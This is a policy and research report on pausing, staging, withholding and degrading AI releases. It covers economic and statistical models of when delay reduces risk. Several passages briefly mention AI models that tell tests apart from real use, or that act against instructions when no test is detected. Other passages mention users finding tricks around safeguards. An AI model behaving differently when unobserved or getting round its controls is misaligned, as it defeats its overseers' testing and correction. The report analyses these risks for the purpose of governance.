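# Staged and Paused Release of AI Systems: Safety Conditions and the Effects of Withholding Service

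## Pauses, staged releases, withheld access and degraded service: what the words mean

A developer can hold back a new AI system in several ways. It can stop training the system, open it to a few users before the rest, refuse it to some people, take it away from people who already have it, or keep offering it but deliberately make it worse. The reasons include safety, a shortage of computing power, commercial advantage and the law. People often confuse these measures, partly because a single announcement can involve two or three of them, and partly because "release" and "deploy" mean different things in different companies and statutes.

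### From training to release

A modern AI system is built around a model, which is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts until the output becomes useful. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make one. They collect and clean data, then begin pretraining, running billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the model. This takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model. Much of this is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for desirable outputs and penalises it for bad ones, as judged by human raters or, in mathematics and programming, by an automatic check of the answer. Finally, developers build a system by combining the model with other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters for harmful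 content. GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system built around several models.

The stages overlap in practice. Developers alternate between post-training and testing, and they keep adjusting models that customers already use. So a company that says it has stopped training may have stopped only one kind of training on one model.

A system's first use is usually internal, meaning that the developer itself uses it, including for research on later systems. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) report in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use highly capable models to automate AI research, with little outside oversight. A limited preview for chosen outsiders may come next. General release is the point at which any ordinary customer can use the system. For some models the developer also publishes the weights, so anyone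 with enough hardware can run a copy. A developer can reverse all the earlier steps, at least in principle. It cannot recall published weights, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and users can remove the safeguards more easily.

Definitions of "deploy" differ in which of these stages they cover. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), limits the term to making a model available to third parties, other than those who mainly develop or evaluate it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on how companies govern internal use, found that in most cases the term could be read more broadly than public release, and that some definitions explicitly include internal use. A promise not to deploy a dangerous model may therefore still allow a company to use it internally, depending on the definition.

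### Release as a matter of degree

Writers usually cite Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) for the idea that release is a matter of degree. Sastry had already questioned the choice between "release" and "not release" in Stanford CRFM's *In response to “On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models”* (2021), and Stanford CRFM's *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (2022) took up her point. Solaiman added a scale, drawn from systems that developers had made public between 2018 and 2022.

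Her scale has six levels. The first is the fully closed system, whose existence may be known only to part of the company. The second is gradual or staged release. Hosted access lets people use the model through a simple interface on the developer's own servers. Access through an API (a connection for other people's software) allows more kinds of use and research, but the developer can still track activity and limit its rate. Downloadable models give users the weights, and fully open systems add everything else, including the training data. More open systems are easier for outsiders to audit and study, but the developer has less control over what outsiders do with them.

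Staged release fits this scale a little awkwardly because it describes a move between levels rather than a level itself. OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019. It appears under "staged", although by 2023 anyone could download it. A developer can also lose control of the process. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

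A system's position on the scale also doesn't determine who can use it in practice. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release from access, which also depends on resources, usability and usefulness. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats openness as a matter of degree; a model with an open licence can still be unusable for people who lack the computers and expertise to run it.

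### Five measures

Solaiman's scale describes what a developer makes available. The table below describes what it holds back.

| Measure | What stops | For whom | For how long | Are users told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | A named activity: training, internal use, testing or release | The developer's own teams; outsiders too, if release is what stops | Until stated conditions hold | Only if the developer announces it |
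| Staged release | Access beyond the present step | Everyone whose turn has not come | Until the developer decides on the next step | Usually |
| Withheld access | Access to a system or part of it | Users who would otherwise have it | Any length, possibly for good | Often, through a refusal; not if the system is secret |
| Withdrawal | A service already in use | Present users | Any length, possibly for good | They find out when it stops, if not before |
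| Degraded service | Nothing stops, but the service is slower, weaker or harder to use than the provider could make it | Some or all users | As long as the provider chooses | Sometimes |

A pause needs an exit criterion, the condition that must hold before the activity resumes. Without one, outsiders can't tell a pause from an abandoned project, or judge whether it ended too early. A staged release needs a decision between steps about whether to continue. A release is merely slow if the company gives the system to a tenth of its customers on Monday and to the rest on Friday regardless of what happens in between.

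A provider can degrade service openly or silently. In a visible fallback, it passes a request to a weaker model and tells the user. Silent degradation means lowering the quality of answers without telling the user, who may then act on a bad answer, believing it is the best available.

In this report, "withdrawal" means roughly what the EU's AI Act calls "recall". The European Commission's *Article 3* uses "recall" for disabling a system already in use, and "withdrawal" for keeping a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market.

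Three invented cases show where the definitions bite.

Suppose a company opens its model to 10,000 people and puts everyone else on a waiting list. This is a staged release if the company studies how those 10,000 use the model and might stop admitting people because of what it finds. If it simply admits more people whenever new chips arrive, the list reflects an ordinary shortage. The company isn't withholding anything in that case, because the people waiting would not have had the service even without the list. Outsiders may not be able to tell the two apart. A company might also make the list tedious on purpose so that only determined applicants get through. Economists call this kind of demand on people's time or effort an ordeal.

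A provider may give paying customers a large model and everyone else a small one. Because it could serve the large model to everyone, the free service is degraded under the definition. This is a broad reading that covers a good deal of ordinary pricing. For safety, disclosure matters more than whether the service counts as degraded. Free users who know they have the small model can allow for its limits, but paying customers can't do so if the provider sends their questions to the small model at busy hours without telling them.

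Suppose a company finishes a model, announces that it is too dangerous to release, and has its engineers use it to develop the next one. If the company has named conditions for resuming release, this is a pause in release. Otherwise it is withheld access, though newspapers might well call it a pause. In both cases the developer still benefits from a model the public can't use, and the risks remain that the model acts against instructions inside the company or that somebody steals the weights.

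### Safety frameworks

Decisions of this kind increasingly refer to a safety framework, a document setting out how a developer will manage the risks of more capable models. It typically names dangerous abilities to test for, thresholds for them, and the safeguards that must be in place once a model crosses a threshold. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, mostly voluntarily. California's law requires developers to publish a framework and comply with it if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and their models took over 10^26 computing operations to train. The framework must cover the decision to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". These developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

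A company's safety framework does not necessarily commit it to pausing development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Amazon 25% on its criterion for halting development. Amazon commits not to deploy a model that crosses a critical threshold without adequate safeguards, but it does not commit to stop developing the model, and it is unclear whether the deployment commitment covers internal use.

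Timing is another gap. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, object that the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind cover whether to deploy a model but not the order in which different groups should receive it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, adds that two equally capable models can need different release policies, because an attacker may have a ready substitute for only one of them.

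### How holding back can change risk

The most obvious effect of withholding a system is that fewer people can misuse it or be harmed through it. Solaiman directly links wider reach to a higher chance of harm. But the effect depends heavily on who is shut out. Commey separates opportunists, who misuse whatever is easy to get, from sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies and organised criminals. Sophisticated adversaries can steal the weights, buy access through a middleman, wait for a competitor's release, or distil the model (train a copy on its answers). Withholding therefore keeps nearly all of the new capability from opportunists but may only delay sophisticated adversaries.

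Holding back a system also gives time to learn about it. Solaiman describes the interval between stages as time to watch malicious users and study possible harms, and she thinks substantial research of this kind takes weeks, months and sometimes years. Laboratory tests alone are not enough because, as Bengio and colleagues report, results before release do not reliably predict behaviour in real use, and models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. But limiting the number of users reduces both the harm a system can do and how much anyone learns about it.

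Defenders can use the interval too, if they get the system before attackers do. Software companies, for instance, can look for security flaws with a new model and repair them. Commey treats this as a race. Let μ be the yearly rate at which the chosen defenders put protection in place, λ the rate at which adversaries obtain a substitute, and τ the length of the head start in years. With random, independent arrival times, the chance that defenders finish before both the adversaries and the public release is

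μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The fraction is the chance that defenders would win with unlimited time, and the bracket is the chance that either side wins before the window closes. With slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and quick adversaries (λ = 4), a one-year window succeeds about 11% of the time, and extending it indefinitely adds almost nothing. With Commey's baseline rates (μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95), it succeeds about 70% of the time. The length of a head start is therefore of little use for predicting success unless both rates are known.

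Landolt and colleagues reach a related result with a simulated contest over software flaws. Defenders have more steps to complete than attackers, since they must find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. When both sides moved from the older model GPT-4o to the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 on the simulation's scale, and defenders ended up hardly better off. Giving the new model to defenders alone brought the frequency down to 0.26. On this account, the benefit comes from giving defenders access first, so withholding the system from everyone does not provide it.

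Other effects work against the developer that holds back. A person who cannot get one AI system may use another, perhaps one with weaker safeguards, which moves the risk without reducing it. Competitors may also catch up. A developer's lead is the time competitors would need to reach its present capability, so a developer with a six-month lead that pauses for four months has two months left if competitors keep working. A pause may also create an overhang, in which chips and know-how accumulate unused and capability jumps when work resumes.

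Solaiman counts lack of access as a harm in itself when it lowers the opportunities of a particular group. Unlike delay, withdrawal also affects people who have already arranged their work or private lives around the system.

### The missing comparison

Suppose a developer gives a model to a thousand firms, waits four months, then opens it to everybody, and nothing terrible happens. The wait may have prevented a disaster, or the model may have been harmless from the start. To find out, the developer would have to release the same model to everybody at once under the same conditions, which it cannot do after a staged release. Comparing delayed models with those released immediately would not settle the question either, because developers hold back the models that worry them, so the delayed group would be riskier to begin with.

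No one can observe the same real system under different release policies, which limits all the evidence on these measures. Researchers can make that comparison in formal models by running the same imaginary system under every policy, but the weakness of these models is their inputs. Commey calls his inputs illustrative, and when he tried 2,048 combinations of them, permanent controlled access came out best in 18.3%. That figure fell to 7.7% with narrower input ranges and rose to 32.3% with wider ones. Landolt and colleagues took their capability figures from a panel of five security experts simulated by a language model. Such work can show what an argument for delay must assume, but not how much risk a real delay removed.

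Case records, from GPT-2 to the training pauses of 2026, show what a developer did, when, and what was discovered between steps. Often the developer is also the main source, and a record covers only what the developer did, not the alternatives. Rules and proposals are evidence of what somebody thought a safe pause requires, but a legal duty to publish a framework does not prove that frameworks work.

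In a natural experiment, an outside event, such as a government ban, cuts off some users but not other, similar users, and the difference between the groups estimates the effect of losing access. Natural experiments are good for learning whether people switch to another system or get less done. They are little help in studying rare catastrophes, and they usually involve people who already had the service, so their results apply better to withdrawing a service than to delaying its first release. Interviews and surveys of people who lose a system can show what the loss meant to them, but the most attached users may be the most likely to respond, which makes it hard to estimate how common the distress is.

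Research on degraded service has the best comparisons, because economists can randomly assign people to wait in a queue or fill in a tedious form. But most of those experiments concern goods and benefits other than AI, and a method that directs a subsidy to the neediest people might do nothing to keep a dangerous tool from those most eager to have it.

Although that comparison is missing, Commey lists what a release review would have to measure: how soon each group could get an adequate substitute, how much release would add to that group's capabilities by a given date, how many people public access would newly enable, how quickly the defenders chosen for access put protection in place and how widely they do so, and how much safeguards deter misuse and hinder legitimate work. A developer could collect some of this from its own partners and customers. The time a criminal group would need to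 find a substitute is much harder to observe, and the case for withholding depends heavily on it.

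## Models of gradual release: what limited use can reveal

Economists have a standard argument for moving slowly when a mistake would be permanent. Waiting has drawbacks, but it preserves the ability to stop if bad news arrives. They call the value of that ability "option value".

A hypothetical AI system has a 20% chance of proving harmful. Society gains 10 if it is harmless and loses 30 if it is harmful, and nobody can withdraw the system once people have built their work around it. Releasing it to everybody today has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If the developer instead waits a year, every gain and loss shrinks by a tenth, but by then everybody knows whether the system is harmful. The developer releases it only if it is harmless, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. Waiting is therefore much better, even though immediate release also has a positive expected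 value.

But the delay helps only if people gain the knowledge during that year. If they don't, it only reduces 2 to 1.8. Economic models of AI adoption disagree about delay largely because they make different assumptions about where the knowledge comes from.

### Learning from the passage of time

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2024, first circulated in 2023) models an economy of many sectors that all start with an old technology. A hypothetical planner acting for society as a whole can switch each sector to a new technology that improves faster. With some probability, the new technology turns out to have very harmful uses, which is called a disaster. If a disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage, which is greater the more capable the technology has become. Some sectors can then switch back to the old technology, while the rest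 are stuck with the new one and the damage it causes.

The planner doesn't know whether a disaster is coming and learns only by waiting to see whether one happens. The planner believes with probability μ that there will be a disaster, which would arrive at a yearly rate λ. As long as none occurs, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20% and set λ at 0.05, so a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, μ is about 8%, and after 40 it is about 3%.

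The planner switches a sector when

this year's gain > μ × λ × η × the loss from being stuck,

where η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back. Early on, μ is high and the new technology is barely better than the old one, so no sector passes the test. As μ falls and the gain grows, the sectors with the least potential damage switch first.

In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, and that future output is discounted by 4% a year. They also assume that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output and that half of the sectors would be stuck. With these numbers, the test keeps every sector on the old technology for about 18 years. About 3% of sectors have switched by year 20, 29% by year 30, and 78% by year 40. Adoption accelerates because expected damage is proportional to μ, so once μ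 is small, each further fall lets the planner switch sectors with much larger potential damage.

The planner adopts the new technology more slowly when the technology improves faster. If it grows by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years rather than about 40. A more capable technology does more damage in a disaster, and with such fast growth most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a few years' delay loses little of it. This result holds only when the damage is large. In a sector where the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces there, faster growth brings adoption forward.

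The model supports the conclusion that adoption should start slowly and speed up when damage is permanent and news arrives whether or not anyone uses the technology. However, these durations are not forecasts. The model assumes the two technologies start out equally good, so the planner would gain nothing from switching in the first year even if there were no danger. The 20% starting belief is double the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts.

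Private firms would adopt the technology faster than the planner because they consider only the damage they bear themselves. A uniform tax on the technology slows adoption in every sector, but it can't change which sectors adopt first, and the sectors most dangerous to society may be the ones where firms themselves have least to lose. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider a regulatory sandbox, in which low-damage sectors choose freely when to adopt and high-damage sectors must wait until a set date. This resembles a staged release, except that the sandbox expands access by type of use, whereas AI developers have usually expanded it by group of users.

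### Learning from use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, news about whether the technology is harmful arrives at the same speed however many sectors use it. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology spreads widely. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this assumption "lab learning" and replaces it. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of finding that out in the first period equals the share of possible use that takes place, so it rises from zero with no use to certainty with full use.

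The invented system from the start of this section shows how much depends on this. In this example, nobody can undo a release. The table gives the average value of releasing the system to different shares of users in the first year and to the rest a year later, unless someone has found by then that it is harmful.

| Share of users in the first year | Time alone reveals the harm | Only use reveals the harm |
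|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| One tenth | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Half | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Everybody | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Releasing to nobody is the best first step if time alone reveals the harm, but the worst of the four options if only use reveals it, in which case releasing to about half of users is best. A small first stage does fairly well in the middle column only because people would have learned of the harm anyway. In the last column, it admits a tenth of the users and has a tenth of the chance of revealing the problem.

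Gans's case for speed is strongest when people can reverse adoption. The planner should then adopt fully in the first period, sometimes even when the expected damage exceeds the expected benefit, because any harm can be limited to one period while the knowledge gained improves every later decision. A planner who thinks harm very likely should still not adopt. When adoption is irreversible, Gans's planner behaves more like Acemoglu and Lensman's. An optimist who would otherwise adopt fully adopts slightly less in case bad news arrives, while a pessimist who would otherwise adopt nothing may allow some use in order to learn.

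So Gans hasn't shown that fast release is generally better, though *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary published by his journal, Economic Policy, comes close to saying so when it concludes that there is "no reason to delay". That conclusion fits the reversible case. In a newspaper article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) himself recommends small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited. His formal model gives them rather weak support because it assumes that learning is proportional to use, so a small experiment reveals only a little. But he chose that rule for simplicity, and it is far too pessimistic for many harms. A failure that occurs in 1% of tasks will almost certainly show up within the first thousand, even if the system goes on to perform millions.

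### Which harms fit which model

Gans offers a way to sort harms by whether they can be studied in a laboratory. Laboratory study works when the process stays the same outside the laboratory, as it roughly does for building materials and many drugs. Many of the harms that worry AI developers most meet this condition. A tester can check whether a model can explain how to make a poison gas and measure how well it finds flaws in software. For such dangers, delaying release can be useful if somebody uses the time for testing.

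Limited trials can mislead about harms that depend on how people respond, and waiting longer before release will not settle the uncertainty. Gans's examples of such harms include misinformation, disruption in schools and the replacement of workers. A school that tries an AI tutor for a term may find that marking has become harder and students less motivated, but miss new ways of learning that would take several years to develop. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a trial but change behaviour once everybody uses it.

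Some harms fit neither model well. An AI system may act against instructions only when it does not detect a test, which makes laboratory results weaker evidence. Yet learning from use is a poor plan if the first clear sign of trouble would be a catastrophe. Gans's model assumes that the planner can bear one bad period and then stop. That assumption is reasonable for cheating in schools but hard to apply to an engineered disease.

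*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. The firm learns both from the scale itself and from the passage of time, since some side effects take time to appear. It may know more than the regulator, and it may care less than society about harm or gain more from success.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how far she would scale up the technology herself, given only her own information, and makes that level a ceiling, which she updates as evidence arrives. The firm may stay below the ceiling without penalty. For a staged release, this might mean a limit of 10,000 users now and 100,000 in spring if the evidence is good, with the spring figure open to revision. They prove that no other policy has a better worst case across everything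 the firm might know and want. If the set of possible scales is finite, it is also the only policy with that worst-case guarantee which the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. A related paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), arrives at a fixed tax combined with a hard quota on experimentation.

The guarantee protects against ignorance about the firm but not against errors in the regulator's own starting beliefs, because the ceiling depends on those beliefs.

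Waiting can also be useful when nobody learns from it, if people spend the time on repairs. Koh and Sanguanmoo can add this to their model by letting a dangerous technology become safe at a rate that is lower at larger scale. Gans finds that when adoption is reversible and knowledge comes from use, the ability to limit harm partly replaces learning, because a society that can cope with the damage has less to gain from an early warning.

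### What a preview without incidents proves

Suppose a developer gives a system to a few partners, who use it for n tasks without a single incident. If the true incident rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. For pilot studies of new therapies, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact solution:

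p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When n is more than about 30, this upper limit is very nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any higher rate would have produced at least one incident with a probability above 95%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug safety monitors use the same "rule of three" when a suspected side effect has not appeared in a trial.

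Suppose 20 partners, about as many as had the preview of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6, each run 1,000 tasks. If there are no incidents in those 20,000 tasks, the bound on the incident rate is 3/20,000, or 1.5 in 10,000. At 100 million tasks a day after public release, that rate would still mean 15,000 incidents daily.

A clean preview is consistent with a true number of zero, but also with one as high as 15,000 a day. The bound is the highest rate that the clean run leaves plausible, so it can greatly exaggerate the danger of something that never happens. To lower the bound to one incident a day, the partners would need 300 million clean tasks, which is 15,000 times the size of the preview and equal to three days of public use. Fifteen thousand rude answers a day may be tolerable, but even one set of usable instructions for a biological weapon a day would be far too many. A small stage is good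 at catching common failures, but a developer needs other evidence about rare and severe ones.

Even the figure of 1.5 in 10,000 assumes that the tasks are independent and that somebody notices every incident. Twenty partners may well run the same few kinds of task thousands of times. In the extreme case where either all of a partner's tasks cause incidents or none do, the preview contains only 20 observations and the exact bound is 14%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a medical study that reports "zero events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If partners notice and report only one incident in ten, the bound becomes ten times higher, and 150,000 incidents a day are compatible with a preview in which none were reported.

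### Where the bound fails

A larger n cures none of the following problems, because in each of them the preview measures the wrong rate.

Developers usually choose early users for their trustworthiness, so the partners' 20,000 tasks provide some evidence about accidents in honest use but none about misuse. If one public task in 1,000 is an attempt at misuse and half of these attempts succeed, the public rate of successful misuse is 5 in 10,000, or 50,000 cases a day. That is more than three times the upper bound from the preview. The partners would have produced no such cases, because none of them was attempting misuse. A developer can fill part of this gap by paying people to attack the system, but the relevant sample size is then the number of attacks.

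Attackers also adapt, whereas the formula assumes a fixed incident rate. Suppose people stumble on a trick for getting round the safeguards once in every ten million tasks. A preview of 20,000 tasks has a 0.2% chance of revealing it. At 100 million tasks a day, people find it about ten times on the first day, and one of them posts it online. After that, the incident rate depends on how many people copy the trick and how quickly the developer blocks it.

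Some harms arise only when a system is widely used. If a coding assistant gives the same flawed code to 20 companies, it creates 20 bugs, but if it gives that code to a million programmers, attackers have a strong reason to exploit the flaw because one method of attack works on a million programs. Effects on schools and labour markets also depend on how widely a system is used. One firm that automates its accounts, for example, does not show what happens to accountants when all firms do. Defining an incident rate per task makes little sense for such effects.

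### Which of these models anyone has tested on data

Some recent models address the phased release of AI, but the two most detailed ones, Landolt and colleagues' contest over software flaws and Commey's race between defenders and adversaries, do not include learning. In Landolt and colleagues' model, the laboratory commits to the length of the window beforehand, and both sides can see everything that happens in the contest. Commey also assumes that the laboratory keeps to its announced timing. Neither laboratory can discover during the window that the system is more dangerous than it thought and then withhold it. Both models therefore describe a scheduled delay, without the decision between steps that makes a release staged.

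None of the release models found has been tested against the results of a real staged release. Acemoglu and Lensman leave empirical work to others, and their replication files contain only the code for the figures. The papers by Gans and by Koh and Sanguanmoo are purely theoretical. Landolt and colleagues calibrate their model on real vulnerability data, but this sets the model's inputs and does not test its predictions. Commey uses public release records and cybersecurity reports to show which of his inputs could be measured, but deliberately does not use them to calibrate his model.

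Software companies have long used a similar method, the canary release, in which they route a small share of traffic to a new version, compare it with the old one and withdraw it if it does worse. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that there is little formal research on canary releases of machine-learning models whose inputs are changing. If the inputs shift during the comparison, a difference between one week and the next may come from the users rather than the model.

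A preview normally records only whether each answer was acceptable. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from the same queries by estimating the probability that the model would answer each one harmfully, for instance by asking it many times. A query that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 looks safe in an ordinary test, but it is a warning if the model will receive millions of similar queries.

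The forecasting method converts each probability into a score, −log(−log p), and plots the ten highest scores in the sample against the logarithm of how rare such scores are. For many kinds of behaviour, the points lie close to a straight line, which can be extended to estimate the risk from the worst query in a much larger set. A test with 1,000 queries shows how the risk grows from the worst 1% to the worst 0.1%, and the line predicts the risk at the worst 0.001%, the single worst query in 100,000.

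Jones and colleagues checked this on models made by Anthropic, where most of them work. Another model wrote queries asking for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, the method underestimated the risk from the worst query in 34% of cases, while a simpler method did in 72%. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision, but the rule of three would have given only an upper limit on the risk.

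*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses similar statistics and reports that estimates from 30% of a set of 7,725 queries reliably approximated the risk in the other 70%. This was a much easier test because the larger part was little more than twice the size of the smaller. The queries were also 309 questions in 25 wordings each, so a random split probably put versions of the same question in both parts.

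In both studies, the "deployment" was a second batch of queries from the same source as the first. Jones and colleagues state that they did not study what happens when the kind of query changes, and that real attackers may adjust to the model. Their method therefore helps with harms that are rare but arise from the same kind of query. A developer whose partners are all well-behaved would still be extrapolating from people who don't use the model as attackers would.

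## Models of a pause among competitors

Unlike the planners in the previous section, a developer with competitors can't wait as long as it likes, because every month of a pause uses up part of its lead. Whether its pause lowers risk depends on how fast it can make its system safer and how fast the others catch up.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a system has a 4% chance per month of causing a catastrophe, and its developer pauses work until safety research lowers that chance to 1%. If the research lowers it exponentially at a rate of 0.2 per month, the pause must last ln(4/1)/0.2, or about 7 months. If the developer's lead is only 3 months, competitors catch up while the chance is still about 2.2% per month. To reach 1% by then, the research would have to lower the chance more than twice as fast, at a rate of 0.46 per month.

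### A ceiling on risk and a deadline for delay

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds a full model of this problem. (Gan and Gans, cited in the previous section, are different economists.) The model covers the "takeoff period", which starts when an AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when an AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A developer divides its growing stock of computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

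The hazard is the monthly rate at which the catastrophe arrives, given that it has not happened yet. For small values it is roughly the chance per month. Gan writes it as

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S).

State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in the world, so it adds up month by month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it adds up with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

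Safety productivity is the amount of knowledge that a given effort in safety research produces. Gan treats it as unknown, and a regulator can at best rule out values below some bound. The risk ceiling limits the hazard. The deadline limits how long each level of capability can be delayed to L months beyond when it would have arrived at full speed, where L is the lead. Competitors enter the model only through L.

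During a pause the step hazard disappears, while the state hazard continues but shrinks as knowledge grows. If the pause lasts d months and adds knowledge at a rate of m a month, it multiplies every later hazard by e^(−md). The developer then follows the same development path, d months late. Gan derives three tests from this.

The pause must start before the hazard exceeds the ceiling, since later research cannot undo earlier exposure. Staying with a model is never more dangerous than advancing from it, so a developer that was within the ceiling will not exceed it by pausing.

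The pause must also last long enough to keep the hazard within the ceiling, c, after it ends. Let h be the highest hazard the developer would later have faced without the pause. A pause of length d lowers h to h × e^(−md), which is within the ceiling only if d is at least ln(h/c)/m.

Finally, it must end within the lead. Every later level of capability arrives exactly d months late, so d can't exceed L. For a pause that starts in time, the condition is therefore

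ln(h/c)/m ≤ d ≤ L.

In the example above, d would have to be at least 7 and at most 3.

### What the model's scenario implies

Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes them as judgments rather than estimates. At full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe, with three quarters of that probability falling in the last three months. Competitors would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped. The ceiling on risk is 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies, and full-speed development exceeds it in month 13.

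If a developer pauses at the start and moves all its capability research into safety, knowledge grows at 0.186 a month, and the highest later hazard would have been 1.20. To pass the monthly test, the pause would have to last ln(1.20/0.0492)/0.186, or 17.2 months, which is about five months longer than the lead allows. A 12-month pause would fail the test but would still cut the total probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%.

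To pass it, the developer would have to keep up the extra safety research after the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so after a year the developer can follow its original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. If it also spends the whole pause year only on safety, it keeps both promises as long as safety productivity is at least 69% of Gan's central value. At that value, an 8% probability of catastrophe remains, and customers get no service for 30 months. Below 57%, no policy keeps both promises.

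Gan obtained the central value by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start, with no growth in computing power, would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The 40% was the AI Futures Project's guess about a different policy, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The large benefit of pausing is therefore nearly an input of the model. The model is useful for working out what else would follow if pauses were that effective, but it doesn't provide evidence that they are.

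Slowing down can do harm if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, a rule limiting capability research to 7.7% of computing power lengthens the takeoff period to 30 months and raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world spends longer with dangerous models.

### Pausing too late and too early

An extra month of pause late in the takeoff period adds more risk than it removes, because the current model is already dangerous to keep and little of the takeoff remains for new knowledge to make safer. In the scenario, a month of pause stops lowering the total risk in month 16.7 if the developer moves its research into safety, and in month 14.8 if it gives all its computing power to customers.

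A pause can also come too early, but only under special conditions. In the main scenario, the best time to start a 12-month pause is at the beginning, even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period. If half of all safety knowledge goes out of date as models advance, the best start moves to month 2, but the gain is negligible. Waiting matters only when both conditions hold. The best start is then month 9.2, and the pause cuts the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for a pause at the beginning. The gain from waiting grows to about six points if the takeoff period lasts 36 months rather than 18.

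The ceiling can make an early pause useless for another reason. Under the same two conditions, Gan checks which start dates let a 12-month pause pass all three tests.

| Ceiling (hazard per month) | Pause needed if it starts at once | Starting months that pass | Largest fall in probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.049 | 35.5 months | None | – |
| 0.15 | 23.5 months | 13.5 to 15.8 | 43.2 points |
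| 0.30 | 16.0 months | 8.5 to 16.7 | 47.9 points |
| 0.50 | 10.5 months | 0 to 17.2 | 47.9 points |

With a ceiling of 0.15, a developer that pauses before month 13.5 learns too little that will still be useful for the final models, and one that waits until after month 15.8 has already exceeded the ceiling. The window for pausing is about ten weeks, and a developer could identify it in advance only by knowing the hazard of models that do not yet exist.

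### How quickly competitors catch up with a leader that stops

The deadline is based on a fixed lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models what might determine that lead. A follower makes progress through its own research and by copying the leader. If the gap in capability is *G*, the follower's own research closes a fixed amount *a* each month and copying closes a fraction *b* of the gap, so the follower advances at a rate of *a* + *bG* per month.

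In this model, the lag is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. If the follower was keeping pace before the pause, the lag is G/(a + bG). The lead is the time the follower needs to catch up once the leader stops, which is ln(1 + bG/a)/b. The lead is longer than the lag because the follower has less to copy as the gap closes, so it slows down until it is advancing only through its own research.

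The AI Futures Project estimates the lag at four to eight months and the lead at about a year. With a six-month lag, these estimates imply that the follower gets about 80% of its progress from copying. The share would be 94% with a four-month lag and 58% with an eight-month lag. Gan inferred these shares from the estimated lag and lead, not from observation.

In his full calibration, a country that pauses alone for 12 months, just long enough for the other to catch up, reduces the global probability of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. A coordinated pause of the same length reduces it to 27%, so pausing alone appears to achieve nearly all of the reduction that a coordinated pause would. This result depends on two strong assumptions.

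In the model, a follower without a leader to copy must rely on its own research, which runs at 13% of the leader's pace at the same capability and date. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months rather than 12.

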